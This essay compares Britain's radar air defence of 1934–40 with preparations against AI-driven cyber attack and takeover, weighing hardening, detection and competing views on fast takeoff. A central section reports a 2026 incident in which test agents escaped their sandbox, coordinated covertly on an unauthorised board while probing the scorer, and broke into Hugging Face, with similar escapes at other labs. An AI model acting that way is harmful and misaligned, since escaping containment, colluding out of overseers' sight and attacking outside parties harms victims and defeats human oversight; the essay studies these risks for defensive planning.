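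Detection also has to lead to a response, and Cortes argues that this link is why radar changed the outcome in 1940. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* (If Anyone Builds It) that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to the warning signs they already have. A company that monitors its models needs someone on duty with the authority to shut one down, just as a radar plot needed a controller who could order a squadron into the air.

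### A threat that planners could describe

In November 1934, before anyone in Britain had tried to detect an aircraft by radar, a report for the Committee of Imperial Defence estimated that the RAF would need sixteen minutes' warning of aircraft approaching at 250 mph, which meant detecting them about seventy miles from the coast. According to Cortes, the Tizard Committee's first target was a range of at least fifty miles, with an error of no more than two or three miles. Planners could set such figures because they knew that the raiders would cross the sea from the Continent, and they could estimate the speed of the aircraft. The German bombers of 1940 flew no faster than the 250 mph assumed in 1934.

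Nobody can write a specification like that for AI. The attacker might be a criminal with a downloaded model, a hostile state, or a model acting on aims its developers never intended. The attack could come through any network connection and look like ordinary traffic until it did damage. RAF controllers could often see a raid forming over France before it set out across the Channel. An AI attack would have no such crossing to make, and the nearest equivalent to that early warning is to watch models while their developers are still training and testing them.

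The danger from AI also grows at a different rate. Bomber speeds roughly doubled between 1935 and 1940, which halved the warning time that a given radar range provided. Radar more than made up for that, as the range at Orfordness rose nearly fivefold between June and December 1935 alone. One measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can usually complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, which devised the measure, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

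| | Doubling time | Growth in 25 months | Growth in 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber speed, 1935–40 | 60 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| AI task length, slower rate | 7 months | 12 times | 210 times |
| AI task length, faster rate | 4 months | 76 times | 11,600 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. No one knows whether either rate will last, and a model that can work on a task for twice as long isn't twice as dangerous. But the last column shows how hard it would be to design a defence in 2026 for the models of 2031, since even choosing between two recent estimates of the doubling time changes the result by a factor of fifty-five.

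Planners could get round this by specifying what has to keep working without specifying the attacker. For example, a health service could require all its hospitals to treat patients for two weeks without their networks, and test whether they can. Such a standard would not go out of date when the models improved, but it would help only against attacks confined to the network.

### Losses, owners and insiders

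The RAF never had to stop every bomber, because the Luftwaffe could not afford heavy losses for long. An attacker using AI loses very little when an attempt fails, and can run the same program again. Suppose a defence stops 99 attempts in every 100, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation changes if a failed attempt exposes the attacker and someone then cuts off their access. That is a strong reason to spend money on detecting attempts as well as blocking them.

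Radar also let the RAF concentrate its squadrons where a raid was heading. Franco points out that the United States responds to natural disasters in much the same way, by sending crews and supplies from unaffected regions. An AI-assisted attack could strike many regions at once, leaving no unaffected region to send help.

Ownership is another difference. Lynch and Cortes both put the cost of Chain Home at about £10 million, a figure both take from the same article by the historian Walter Kaiser. It is ten times what the Treasury earmarked for the work in December 1935, and may cover later years or more equipment. At either cost, one ministry could order the whole chain, whereas Keast-Butler has no such power over the companies whose computers she wants to protect. She could only tell them that cyber security was a critical priority and ask them to act immediately.

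Chain Home worked because friends and enemies were normally on different sides of the coast. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might already be inside the systems the defenders were protecting, because companies and governments are giving models access to them. Keast-Butler said GCHQ was putting the most advanced models deeper into its own operations. GCHQ also plans a national defence in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would look for attacks on airlines, telecoms firms and other large companies. Using agents may well be the best way to keep up with fast attackers, but somebody would also have to check them.

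### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 illustrates some of these problems. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). During a test of their hacking ability, the agents had got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

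A separate investigation by METR, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR judged that they had mostly been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

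Detection was poor in this case. Chain Home usually gave warning before a raid reached the coast, whereas OpenAI identified the attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it. There were 70,000 messages that could have been noticed. At Pearl Harbor the radar operators at least reported what they saw, but it isn't clear that anyone was watching during this attack.

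The incident did lead other organisations to look for similar behaviour. Franco writes that Anthropic reviewed its recent cyber security tests and found three cases in which its own models had reached the internet and entered another organisation's systems without permission. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed until after the damage was done. Meta, a firm called Frontier Security and the UK AI Security Institute also reported possible rogue behaviour.

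OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which, Franco says, may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. If that is right, a routine check of the connection would have prevented the break-ins, which supports the case for ordinary hardening. Such a mistake also shows a weakness in the comparison between AI tests and air exercises. The RAF's bombers carried no bombs in the August 1939 exercise, so a mistake could not have destroyed Tilbury. A model in a hacking test is using its real abilities, and only the barrier around the test keeps it from real targets.

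### Does hardening matter if AI improves itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this kind of warning is the only kind anyone will get. They write that once a rogue superintelligence exists, "humanity has essentially already lost". They reason that an AI capable of defeating humanity could also wait until it could win, so a clumsy attack that people survive must come from a much weaker system. People may learn the wrong lesson from such an attack. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for instance, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI faster to defend against the next one.

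Their case depends as much on the time available as on the strength of the opponent. *The Problem*, an online essay that makes a similar argument, holds that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. A defence that takes years to build could then be obsolete before it was finished. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of the most advanced AI. A guest commentary for RUSI similarly argues that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence and press other countries to follow, because the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models only with their consent, could not protect the country from it.

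Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Baldwin, who wanted bombing restricted or outlawed, than to Tizard. Baldwin underrated the defenders, partly because he did not foresee radar. His mistake shows that informed people can be too sure that no defence is possible. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because a bomber could not study the defence and think of a way round it, as an AI might.

The Hugging Face break-in counts a little against their account of warnings. In August 2025 they wrote that the warning signs so far had come from contrived laboratory tests, that the world had shrugged them off, and that AIs might do nothing unambiguously alarming while they were still weak enough to be safe. Eleven months later, agents attacked a real company and the industry took notice. It is less clear whether the industry learned the right lesson, and on their view a weaker system's failure is little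 guide to how a stronger one would behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who would put resilience first, start from the opposite view. Their Knight Columbia essay describes AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, which people can and should keep under control. They argue that organisations adopt new tools slowly, and part of their evidence is that factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned them around it, nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. On this view AI's effects will arrive over decades, and regulators can respond as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, when they added circuit breakers that halt trading.

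Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, so the speed of research matters little. That is the weakest part of their case, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the idea that AI will spread slowly and the idea that strict limits hold back its progress. It also objects to postponing preparations for risks that seem remote.

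A middle view is that hardening would help against weaker systems and in a slower takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring changes far faster than institutions are designed to handle. A superintelligence that shared human aims might solve some of the problems this causes, but others would arrive before the superintelligence did, so people have to prepare for those. Defenders would have AI tools of their own in the meantime. According to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026), GCHQ hopes to have the system running within five years. That would be early enough for a takeoff that lasted a decade, but too late for one that began next year and took months.

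How much this middle position is worth depends on how likely a takeover by AI is, and a forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a simple way to estimate it. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent and another at 1 per cent. Preparations that do nothing to prevent a takeover pay off only if there isn't one, which is 40 per cent of the time for the first person and 99 per cent for the second. The pessimist should therefore value them at

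40 / 99 ≈ 0.4

of what the optimist does. Work that does prevent takeover is worth sixty times as much to the pessimist, so he would fund it first, but the other preparations would still be worth something to him. At a 99 per cent chance of takeover, their value falls to about a hundredth of the optimist's.

Hardening fits neither category neatly. Better security against the theft of models, or against an AI copying itself onto other people's computers, could stop a weaker system from becoming dangerous, which would lower the chance of takeover itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this fails against the system that matters most. The disagreement therefore depends on how long AI would remain dangerous but beatable, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

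### The trouble with choosing a success

Jordan, in *Invented and Predicted Futures*, complains that people see British air defence too much through the victory of 1940. Lynch quotes Kaiser's judgement that such a major technical advance has probably "never before or since" gone into such wide and successful use so quickly. If Kaiser is right, Chain Home is close to the best case, and other defences will usually go less well. The Tizard Committee's programme also included infra-red detection and aerial mines, which had the same head start but did not produce a usable defence by 1940.

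Yudkowsky and Soares offer a less encouraging example, in which governments did little with the warnings they had. For years before Covid, some biosecurity experts warned that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and they were especially worried about research that made viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side on where Covid came from, but they argue that the possibility of a laboratory leak was reason enough to end the riskiest work. In August 2025 that work was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

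Choosing only failures would mislead in the other direction. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online catalogue of historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, collects cases to show that the fears follow earlier patterns. A fairer test would list the defences that people began years before a feared danger, whatever the outcome, and count how many were ready when it came.

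Even Chain Home is weaker evidence for the value of lead time than its fame suggests. Lynch thinks that without it the RAF would probably have lost more fighters on the ground and the Luftwaffe would have dropped more bombs on British cities, but that Germany might still have failed to break Britain's will or ability to fight.
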